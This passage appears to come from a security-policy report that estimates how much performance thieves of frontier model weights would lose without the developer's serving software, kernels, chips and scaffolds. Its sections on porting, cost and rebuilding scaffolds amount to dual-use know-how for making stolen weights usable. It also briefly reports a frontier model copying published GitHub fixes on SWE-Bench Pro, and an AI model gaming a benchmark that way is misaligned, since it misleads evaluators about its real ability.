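The third fault came from a change in the code that chooses tokens. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and fixed it there on 4 September, about ten days after it began. It applied the same fix to Opus 3 on 12 September because users' complaints were consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not give the share of requests that the second and third faults affected.

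Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug also appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran nearby and whether the engineers had debugging tools on.

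Thieves who have the developer's code will sometimes misjudge what a few of its lines are for when they port it to other chips, as Anthropic's own engineers did when maintaining theirs. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, in which the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and that exposed the compiler bug.

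Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another such failure, from March and April 2026. One change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once after a long pause. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human review and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug broke much the same rule that OpenAI gives for gpt-oss, which is to keep the model's reasoning between tool calls.

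Thieves would have some advantages over Anthropic. They could run one model on one kind of chip and leave the software alone once it worked, whereas Anthropic serves millions of people on three kinds of hardware and changes its software constantly. But thieves would have far fewer users whose complaints could reveal a fault. Even in the worst hour of the routing fault, most requests were unaffected, so a thief running Claude in that condition would still have had a very good model.

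### Checking a copy without the original

Almost every repair described above began with a comparison. Azure's customers could see other companies' scores, and vLLM had Moonshot's. OpenAI gives companies serving gpt-oss a script that tests tool calls, and OpenAI expects no invalid requests and success rates above 90%. The companies can then run the same benchmarks as OpenAI and check that their results are close to its published ones. Thieves running an unreleased model would have nothing to compare against unless they also stole the developer's internal test results.

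Ordinary benchmarks are the most obvious substitute. Thieves can run the model under different settings and keep those that score best, on the assumption that the developer's own settings worked well. This ranks the settings but doesn't show how much better the model could be. Small losses also take many runs to detect. On a 500-question test where a model gets 37% right, chance can move a single run's score by about two points, enough to hide a one-point loss.

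The checks need only modest computing power. Moonshot's current set, released with Kimi K2.6, took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A state laboratory could run dozens of such checks side by side. It would be more likely to run short of ideas about what to change, because it would have to suspect that the developer's software included something like the Enforcer before it could test for its absence.

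Published scores help if the developer has announced the model before release or has reported an internal model's results to show progress. They are only a rough target, because a score can also depend heavily on the developer's scaffold.

A released model from the same family is probably the best substitute. If the stolen model does worse than its public predecessor on hard problems, something is almost certainly wrong. If it does better, it may still fall short of what the developer gets from it. An open-weight model from the family is more useful, because thieves can run it on their own software and compare the results with its published scores. That tests every part the two models share, which may include the tokenizer and most of the prompt format, but not whatever is new in the stolen one.

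A loose check is enough for many purposes. For example, someone who wants working code can see whether the code works. The missing reference matters more to people who need the last few points of performance on long tasks, where small errors accumulate, and to people who want to keep training the model.

### Why small differences matter more in training

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of late training. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, so developers usually use a fast inference engine for that and a separate training engine to calculate the adjustments.

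Both engines load the same weights but give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this happens because the engines differ in their kernels, their precision and the order in which they add numbers. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the resulting drift token by token through one answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

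For a token y that follows the text h, the mismatch is a ratio:

k = p_train(y | h) / p_infer(y | h)

Here p_train is the probability in the training engine and p_infer is the probability in the engine that wrote the attempt. If the engines agreed exactly, k would always be 1. The ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If k were 1.0001 for every token, an attempt of 20,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 7.4. Real errors go in both directions and largely cancel, but more error can build up over a long attempt.

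When a person only uses the model, a slightly different probability occasionally changes a word, and the answer is usually just as good. These differences matter more in training, which treats the model's attempts as if the training software's own probabilities had produced them. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) shows that this biases the direction in which the weights move. The bias enters at every update, and according to *FP8-RL* (2026) it can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference in a score can send a token to different experts.

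Researchers have published many remedies. The most common is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by k, with a cap so that a few extreme values don't dominate. For mixture-of-experts models, the software can record which experts processed each token and use the same ones during training. Another remedy is to switch from BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, to FP16, which covers a narrower range but keeps three more binary digits of precision, making its rounding steps eight times finer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several others, including kernels whose results don't depend on how many requests the engine handles at once.

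Correcting the update leaves another problem, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* calls the deployment gap. Training finds the weights that work best in the training engine, but those weights may not work best in the engine that serves the model. The gap would also affect thieves who never trained the model, because its developer tuned the weights on other software, but it would probably be one of the smaller causes of lost performance for them.

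Thieves who want to use reinforcement learning therefore need to port the model to two engines and make those engines agree closely. Public tools make this easier than it was. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and software, reports a claim by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, that the log-probabilities from its two engines for GLM-5.3 agreed to within about one part in ten million. Z.ai's training framework and the two engines it connects are all open source. Thieves would still need to add code to both engines for any layer the engines don't already support.

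Thieves can check their work by comparing the two engines, which requires nothing from the developer. But if the same engineers wrote the same wrong formula into both, the engines would agree and the comparison would miss the error. Further training might hide the error, since the weights would adapt to the faulty software and the scores would rise. The thieves would then have a model that worked on their own machines, but they would not know how much of its original ability they had lost.

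Simpler kinds of further training, such as training on a fixed set of written examples, avoid most of this problem. No inference engine produces the text, so there aren't two sets of probabilities that could differ. The thieves would still need the right prompt format and a sound port, but small numerical differences would do much less harm.

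## Kernels, chips and the cost of serving

Thieves whose port gives the right answers may still find the model too slow or too expensive for their purpose, because they lack the developer's efficient software or enough chips. People often confuse these two problems because both make the model write too few tokens per second. Engineers can speed up the software on the chips they already have, but a shortage of chips lasts until the thieves buy or rent more.

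### Why correct code can be slow

An engine can run every operation in a layer with general routines from a standard library such as PyTorch. These compute the same formulas as specialised kernels, so the output should be the same apart from small rounding differences. They take longer because each routine must start up, do one step and write its intermediate result to the chip's main memory, where the next routine reads it back. A specialised kernel combines several steps and keeps the intermediate results close to the circuits that use them.

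SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes an extreme case in which an engine called TileRT turns the whole writing stage into one kernel. Running GLM-5 on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, TileRT wrote 494 tokens a second for one user, 1.9 times the best result from a conventional engine. In August 2026 it worked for only a few models, because changing the attention step makes much of TileRT's plan useless. A developer's most specialised kernels may be just as hard to adapt to another model, but thieves who stole them along with the model they fit would not need to adapt them.

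Batching, which means processing many users' requests together, can save even more. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it generates text for one user, the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. With batching, the chip can use the weights for every request in the batch each time it reads them. In one of SemiAnalysis's examples, each chip handled about 200 tokens per second when every user received 260 per second, and about 5,900 when every user received 25.

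Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get this saving, because different users' tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for one token, but it may have to read nearly all of them for a large batch.

Caching saves the engine from repeating work on text it has already processed. Over 24 hours in February 2025, users sent DeepSeek's service 608 billion tokens, 56% of which were already in the cache, according to the company's own account, which a blog reposted as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). The share can be much higher for coding agents, which resend almost the same long text at every step. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real coding sessions, the median request is 140,000 tokens long, and an ideal cache would typically hold about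 99% of it already.

A model too large for one chip must be split across several, and how engineers divide it affects the cost. The simplest method cuts every tensor into pieces, so the chips must constantly exchange partial results. With a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can instead give each chip a few whole experts. If they use enough chips, each one stores few weights and has room for a larger batch.

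### Fitting Mistral Large 4 on a server

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, is a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) reports 1.05 trillion parameters, or individual weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported 49 billion active parameters when Mistral offered a preview in October. The weights have been available since 29 October, and every example in Mistral's instructions uses eight GPUs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

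At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. The cloud company Spheron lists Nvidia's H200 chip as having 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1.128 terabytes, enough to hold the weights with 78 gigabytes to spare.

That spare memory has to hold the cache for every user. The amount each token needs depends on the design of the attention layers. At an assumed 100 kilobytes per token, 78 gigabytes would hold 780,000 tokens, enough for 78 people with 10,000 tokens each or five coding agents with 140,000 each. It would not hold a single input of a million tokens, the length Mistral advertises. The real capacity would be lower, because the engine also needs working memory.

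| Set-up | Total memory | Weights | Left for users | Agents with 140,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, one byte per parameter | 1,128 GB | 1,050 GB | 78 GB | 5 |
| One server, 4-bit version | 1,128 GB | 610 GB | 518 GB | 37 |
| Two servers, one byte per parameter | 2,256 GB | 1,050 GB | 1,206 GB | 86 |

Doubling the number of chips multiplies the room for users by 15, because the second server doesn't need its own copy of the weights. Thieves who can barely fit a model can serve far fewer users than thieves with a few more chips.

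Lautier gives the 610-gigabyte figure in *Mistral Large 4* and says that Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips for this version. Older chips such as the H200 would need kernels that unpack the 4-bit numbers. Unsloth has compressed the model further, to as little as 233 gigabytes, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much ability it loses. Thieves who are short of chips could also give up some ability to make a stolen model smaller.

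Memory speed sets another limit. SemiAnalysis gives the combined memory speed of an eight-chip H200 server as 38.4 terabytes per second. Reading 52 gigabytes of active weights for each token would allow a single user at most about 740 tokens per second. With 250 users, the server might have to read all 1.05 terabytes of weights at every step. That would limit it to about 37 steps per second, but each step would produce a token for every user, for a total of about 9,100 tokens per second. Real systems fall well short of these limits. With weights stored at one byte per parameter, a single server would also have room for only about 3,000 tokens of text per user.

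Two SemiAnalysis benchmark pages show how much a shortage of memory can raise the cost of serving a model. Both cover DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, at 50 tokens per second for each user. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per chip, at $0.34 per million tokens. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip on the older H100, at $4.38 per million tokens. The two chips have nearly the same computing power, but the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s cannot hold the model at one byte per parameter, so it has to run across two or more servers with slower links between them. The inference engines and test dates also differed, so memory may not explain the whole 13-fold gap.

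### How closely outsiders matched DeepSeek's system

DeepSeek built an elaborate system for serving its models, and outsiders tried to reproduce it. Their attempt is a useful case for estimating what a thief loses without the developer's serving software. DeepSeek's statistics run to 28 February 2025. On 5 May, 66 days later, the team behind the open-source SGLang engine published its version in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). It ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100 chips in 12 servers.

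SGLang reads prompts (prefill) and writes answers (decode) on separate groups of servers, and sends the cache from the first group to the second. It separates the two jobs because reading needs a lot of computing power, writing mostly needs fast memory, and a new prompt interrupts other users' answers if the same chips do both.

It also spreads the experts over many chips, but a few experts get most of the tokens, so the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek makes extra copies of the popular experts and arranges them to even out the load. With 32 copies added to the 256 experts, this made SGLang 1.49 times faster at reading and 2.54 times faster at writing. Another technique splits each batch in two, so that the chips can calculate with one half while they exchange data for the other. That raised reading speed by 27% to 35% for the same amount of text.

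Together, these methods made text generation up to 5.2 times as fast as a simpler arrangement on the same chips. The table compares SGLang's results with DeepSeek's, per server of eight chips.

| System | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's published test profile | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
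| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

SGLang's measured output speed looks better than DeepSeek's, but its test used shorter texts and larger batches. Its measured input speed was 20% below DeepSeek's profile. LMSYS's claim to come within about 6% of DeepSeek's input speed and 7% of its output speed depends on simulation. For input, the team assigned tokens to experts at random to imitate a perfectly even load. For output, it inserted dummy work to imitate multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together. It also assumed that 70% of the drafts would be right.

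Users also waited two to five seconds for the first token and then received about ten tokens per second. Such slow responses would annoy customers but would hardly matter to thieves who left a model running overnight.

The team had a lot of help. DeepSeek had published its design for splitting batches and the libraries for exchanging data between experts, multiplying their tensors and balancing their load. LMSYS thanks more than 20 SGLang contributors by name, as well as engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and elsewhere. Some of the work, including the method for dividing the attention layers, came from an earlier version of SGLang. Capable people therefore took 66 days to assemble a system from published parts, which is little guide to how long they would need to invent the parts.

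But thieves today would not need to invent them either. By June 2025, the same approach was running on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each chip generated text 2.7 times as fast as an H100. By July the approach was serving a different company's model, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The rival engine vLLM has since reached a reported 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 with DeepSeek's models. A closed developer's system may contain further improvements unknown to outsiders, but thieves with a model of a familiar type would start from public software that already has these large savings built in.

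The SGLang result suggests that thieves who started from the simpler arrangement would get about a fifth as much output from the same chips. That would be a serious loss for a business, but a thief with a modest workload could make up for it by renting five times as many chips or waiting longer for the output.

### Moving to other chips

Kernels matter more when thieves have to use a different make of chip. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test because outsiders measured its speed on several makes from its release on 24 April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and a new form of compressed, sparse attention. LMSYS announced in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) that SGLang supported the model on launch day for both serving and reinforcement learning. Shan, Quilici and Chen found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) that SGLang and vLLM mostly worked on Nvidia chips immediately,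 but Nvidia's own engine needed more than a week because a hard-coded dimension corrupted its output.

Later tuning on Nvidia chips brought moderate gains. Shan and colleagues measured an improvement of about 1.7 times for vLLM on the B200 by early June. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a fivefold gain on the newer GB300 over about the same period, though its last result used multi-token prediction and its first did not.

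AMD's MI355X chip started much further behind. The model ran on it a day after release, but used a general PyTorch routine in place of a missing attention kernel, and 8-bit weights because the 4-bit ones did not yet work. Eight users each received 2.4 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. By 21 May, 26 days later, the same number of chips served 256 users at 9.4 tokens per second each. Throughput per chip, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, had risen from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second.

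SemiAnalysis calls this a 110-fold gain, but that figure compares throughput with eight users to throughput with 256. The first-day software reached 67 tokens per second per chip with 64 users, so the best total throughput rose about 33-fold. Part of the gain came from switching to 4-bit weights. Shan and colleagues credit almost all of the gain to real kernels replacing the PyTorch routines. Four people made most of the 31 changes.

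After all this work, Nvidia's B200 was still about five times faster when each user received 15 to 30 tokens per second. AMD's chip has 12% more computing power and 1.6 times as much memory, which is equally fast. Its links to neighbouring chips are slower, but SemiAnalysis thinks they explain little of the gap in an eight-chip server and attributes nearly all of it to software. AMD's engineers knew the chip well and had a public model to work from, so a month seems optimistic for thieves trying to reach full speed on an unfamiliar chip. But if the thieves had working architecture code, they could get slow answers within a day or two.

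A Chinese state laboratory might want to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's Ascend line, according to Shan and colleagues, and Huawei's documentation describes support from the day of release. Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders* relays a similar claim by Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker, which adapted vLLM and published its code. Both companies had presumably prepared before the launch, so release-day support doesn't show how long the ports took. The ports matter to thieves mainly because the code now exists. Thieves could reuse much of it for a stolen model that resembled V4, but with a model that had different layers they might begin where AMD did.

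Less public evidence is available about models that developers run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The weights are only numbers, so they would work on other chips, though thieves would have to convert them if those chips did not support the number format. The thieves would also need architecture code for a suitable engine and replacements for any kernels that the developer had written for its chips. General routines could replace those kernels at first, as they did on AMD's chips.

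The plan for splitting the model might need to change as well. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the GB300's advantage to its fast links, which join 72 chips so that data passing between experts doesn't have to cross a slower network. Thieves with ordinary eight-chip servers would lose speed if they used a plan that relied on such links, or one made for a large group of TPUs.

None of these obstacles looks permanent. Unsloth fixed Google's Gemma 2 code for GPUs. Anthropic already runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, so thieves who copied its code might find a version that suited their chips.

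### Whether heavy inference protects the weights

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues that stolen weights could lose value even if thieves run them efficiently. He considers a case in which developers stop making training runs larger and instead let each model compute much more before it answers. If training stays at GPT-4's level while the computing for each task grows 100-fold, stealing the weights saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls about fourfold each year. The thieves still have to pay for the computing each task requires. If they use the model as widely as its developer does, this will cost them far more than they saved on training.

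DeepSeek's service used an average of 227 servers, or about 1,800 chips, in February 2025. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 per chip per hour. That is about $32 million a year, less than half the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. If each task took 100 times as much computing, the cost would be $3.2 billion a year, and Ord's conclusion would clearly hold for anyone trying to copy the whole service.

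The argument depends on where developers spend the extra computing. Ord also discusses the possibility that they use it during training, for example by having a model work on problems at length and then training a new model on its best answers. The improvement is then in the weights, so a thief gets it without having to do the extra computing. Developers have clearly been doing something like this. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4's score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the final release, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model may also have been using more tokens per task, but it was no larger.

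Ord's comparison with the cost of training also leaves out thieves who would have to go without such a model if they did not steal one, either because they could not train one at any price or because they want one without its developer's restrictions.

The conclusion is weakest for thieves who need only a few runs. The AMD measurements can be used to estimate how much slow software would delay them. The table below uses SemiAnalysis's speeds for eight-chip servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

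| Job | First-day software | After 26 days of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One run that writes 100,000 tokens, on a shared server | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 million tokens, in many parallel runs on one server | 19 days | 14 hours |
| 10,000 copies working at once | 1,250 servers, at 2.4 tokens per second per copy | 40 servers, at 9.4 tokens per second per copy |

These are rough estimates, because SemiAnalysis tested prompts of about 8,000 tokens and a long run would slow down as its text grew. At $2 per chip per hour, the first-day software would cost about $74 per million tokens written, and the tuned software about $2.20. RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, would have been much too low for the first-day software. But a criminal group looking for a flaw in a bank's software could easily afford $74, and the 11-hour wait might not matter to it either.

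With the slow software, a state that wants 10,000 copies to do AI research would need 10,000 chips, at a cost of $480,000 a day, and each copy would work at a quarter of the speed. Good kernels would reduce that to 320 chips and about $15,000 a day. The state would have strong reason to spend a month or two on kernels first, so for this purpose the software barrier is a delay of about a month or two. After that, the number of chips limits how many copies it can run.

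Between these cases is a thief with a single problem that needs an enormous amount of computing. Ord raises this possibility himself when he discusses laws that apply only above a certain amount of training. He offers a rule of thumb in which P is the computing used in pre-training and I is the computing used per task, both counted in factors of ten:

effective scale = P + 0.7 × I

Using 100,000 times the normal computing on a few important tasks would raise the model's effective scale by a factor of about 3,000 (3.5 factors of ten), as if the developer had trained a model that much larger. An answer that normally takes 1,000 tokens would then take 100 million, which is the second job in the table. One server with slow software would take 19 days to do this, and 33 such servers could do it in about 14 hours if the work divides into separate attempts.

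That estimate assumes the extra computing keeps helping. Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computing adds nothing until researchers find a better method. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, so the plateau can come only after a very large increase in computing. But some methods for coordinating and checking so many attempts are in the developer's software, and thieves who had only the weights would have to supply their own.

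## Scaffolds and internal tools

A model only produces text, so on a long task its scaffold determines what it can do and what it remembers. Thieves who took only the weights would lack the scaffolds that the developer built for its products and its own staff. They could download a public scaffold in minutes, but the stolen model might do much worse in it than in the developer's.

### What a scaffold does during a task

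When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a large program, the scaffold first sends the model general instructions and a description of each tool. It then runs the tools the model calls and adds the results to the history. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that the scaffold also controls retries, summaries of earlier work and when the agent stops.

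Scaffolds differ a lot in how much they do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three that anyone can use. Anthropic's Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent only 800. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they compact a long history into a shorter one. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, *DCAS*, 2026). It has one tool, which runs typed commands, and it stops when the history becomes too long for the model. That can happen on hard tasks, where one model averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent.

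### What a model loses with its memory

The most striking recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. The model isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to learn from the result of each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

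| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast overall.

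OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff, puzzled by a low score, read through the model's attempts. They found that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the official harness also differed from the conditions the model was trained in.

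Thieves could fix this problem easily. OpenAI hides the reasoning from its customers, who rely on its service to retain it. In a stolen copy, the reasoning would be ordinary output, and the scaffold would only have to leave it in the history. The thieves could also ask the model to summarise a long history, though OpenAI's own method might work better. OpenAI recommends both settings to customers, so they are not secret, but an unreleased model could depend on some other feature that its developer has never described.

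### Smaller effects in coding

Well-made scaffolds differ much less on coding benchmarks. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%.

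Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest of the seven models, and so the closest to a stolen frontier model. It solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code probably leads the other two by zero to four points, but it had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, likewise puts the advantage of developers' own scaffolds at 2% to 4% for Claude and Gemini models.

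Some models can do worse with particular scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, scored eight to nine points lower with OpenCode than with the other two, probably because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, so thieves could not tell from one model's results which scaffold would suit another model.

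*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results for three open-weight models, each run in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, and Inkling between 21 and 32. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi.

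Earlier comparisons found larger gaps between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in that benchmark, so differences in network access may account for some of the older gaps.

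All these scaffolds worked properly, but a thief's first attempt might not. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when connected to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. How a scaffold handles old text also matters more when the model has little room for it. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time and compared two ways of managing the history. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the model got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Thieves with too few chips to hold long histories would face a similar limit, so a poor scaffold would hurt their results more than it would hurt the developer's.

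Memory may explain much of the contrast with ARC-AGI-3. A coding agent that loses its earlier reasoning can read the files and run the tests again, whereas a model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game knows the rules only from what it has observed. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the history, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts compared with OpenCode's 36, a difference that could be due to chance. A research project lasting several days may be more like the games, since an agent learns things along the way that aren't in any file unless it writes them down.

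### Models trained in one scaffold

Developers often run reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, so the model practises with particular tools and a particular layout. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that trains its models in the same scaffold that it ships to customers. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists three habits that a model can pick up from a single scaffold:

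- It gets used to one format for requesting tools, and makes more errors in another.
- It relies on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier steps.
- It waits for the scaffold to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans badly without those cues.

Thangarajah and colleagues measured the effect on small open-weight models that other developers had trained on records from the OpenHands scaffold. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two of these models solved, each below its base model.

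| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego scored 8.4% because OpenCode could not read the model's tool requests, so most attempts contained no usable action. An engineer would notice this format failure on the first day, but the Nebius model's drop from 49.7% to 20.4% would be harder to diagnose.

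Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the extra training caused the divergence, because the starting models' scores are closer together. Those scores are closer in percentage points but not always in proportion. Switching from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent cut Qwen3-32B's score by 72% and SWE-Lego's by only 29%, so part of the gap arises because weaker models do worse in a minimal scaffold. The trained models still beat their starting models in every case except the one with mismatched formats. Thieves with the wrong scaffold would lose some of the benefit of the developer's training, but probably not all of it.

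Developers can reduce this dependence by training a model in several scaffolds, as KAT-Coder's did. Even so, *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that a version of KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than its starting model in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Claude Opus 5.5 seems much less dependent, since it works almost equally well in scaffolds that Anthropic didn't write. But Anthropic sells that model to customers who use many scaffolds. A developer has less reason to prepare a model for unfamiliar scaffolds while only its own staff use it, so an unreleased model could be more dependent than a released one.

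Thieves could also retrain the model to suit their own scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of just 576 successful runs in Claude Code, which raised its score there from 42.8% to 52.8%. A port with small numerical errors can support this kind of training because the examples are fixed. The model gained only 1.6 and 3.8 points in two other scaffolds, but a thief needs it to work well in only one.

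### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published Claude Code's source code by mistake. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Fortune (2026) reported that the code had around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release and said it was "not a security breach".

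The archive contained no weights. Business Today's *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (2026) reported that it exposed the system prompts, the connections to tools and the procedures for running several agents together. It also revealed features that Anthropic had built but not released. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, mentions one that lets the agent keep working while its user is away, and another that reviews the last session and applies its lessons to later ones.

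Outsiders copied the code and began to analyse it within hours. By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Shrivastava relays a report that a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, rebuilt the core of the program in Python overnight with the help of an AI coding tool.

Jin's speed suggests how quickly thieves could adapt a scaffold if they had its code. It is weak evidence about thieves who have never seen the code, because he could consult the original and the news reports don't describe any test of whether his version worked as well. Dunya News' *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in 'error'* notes that independent developers had also partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, which they could do because it runs on customers' computers. A scaffold that only the AI developer's staff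 use would be harder to study from outside.

Liu and Han's scores are better evidence for someone with no access to the code. Opus 5.5 scored perhaps two points higher with the half a million lines of software than with a public program of about 100 lines, at least on software repairs. Some of those half a million lines handle security and usage data collection, which a thief would not need.

### Rebuilding a scaffold by trial

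Thieves can tune a scaffold without knowing what the developer's looked like, and software can do much of the tuning. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier scaffolds, writes a new version, tests it and repeats. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which summarises work of this kind, reports that different models made completely different changes when they started from the same scaffold and used the same algorithm. It also reports that another such system, HarnessX, improved results by an average of 14.5% across 15 model-benchmark pairs. Some of these gains may come from fitting the scaffold to the test. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study that found limited improvement on tasks not used in the tuning.

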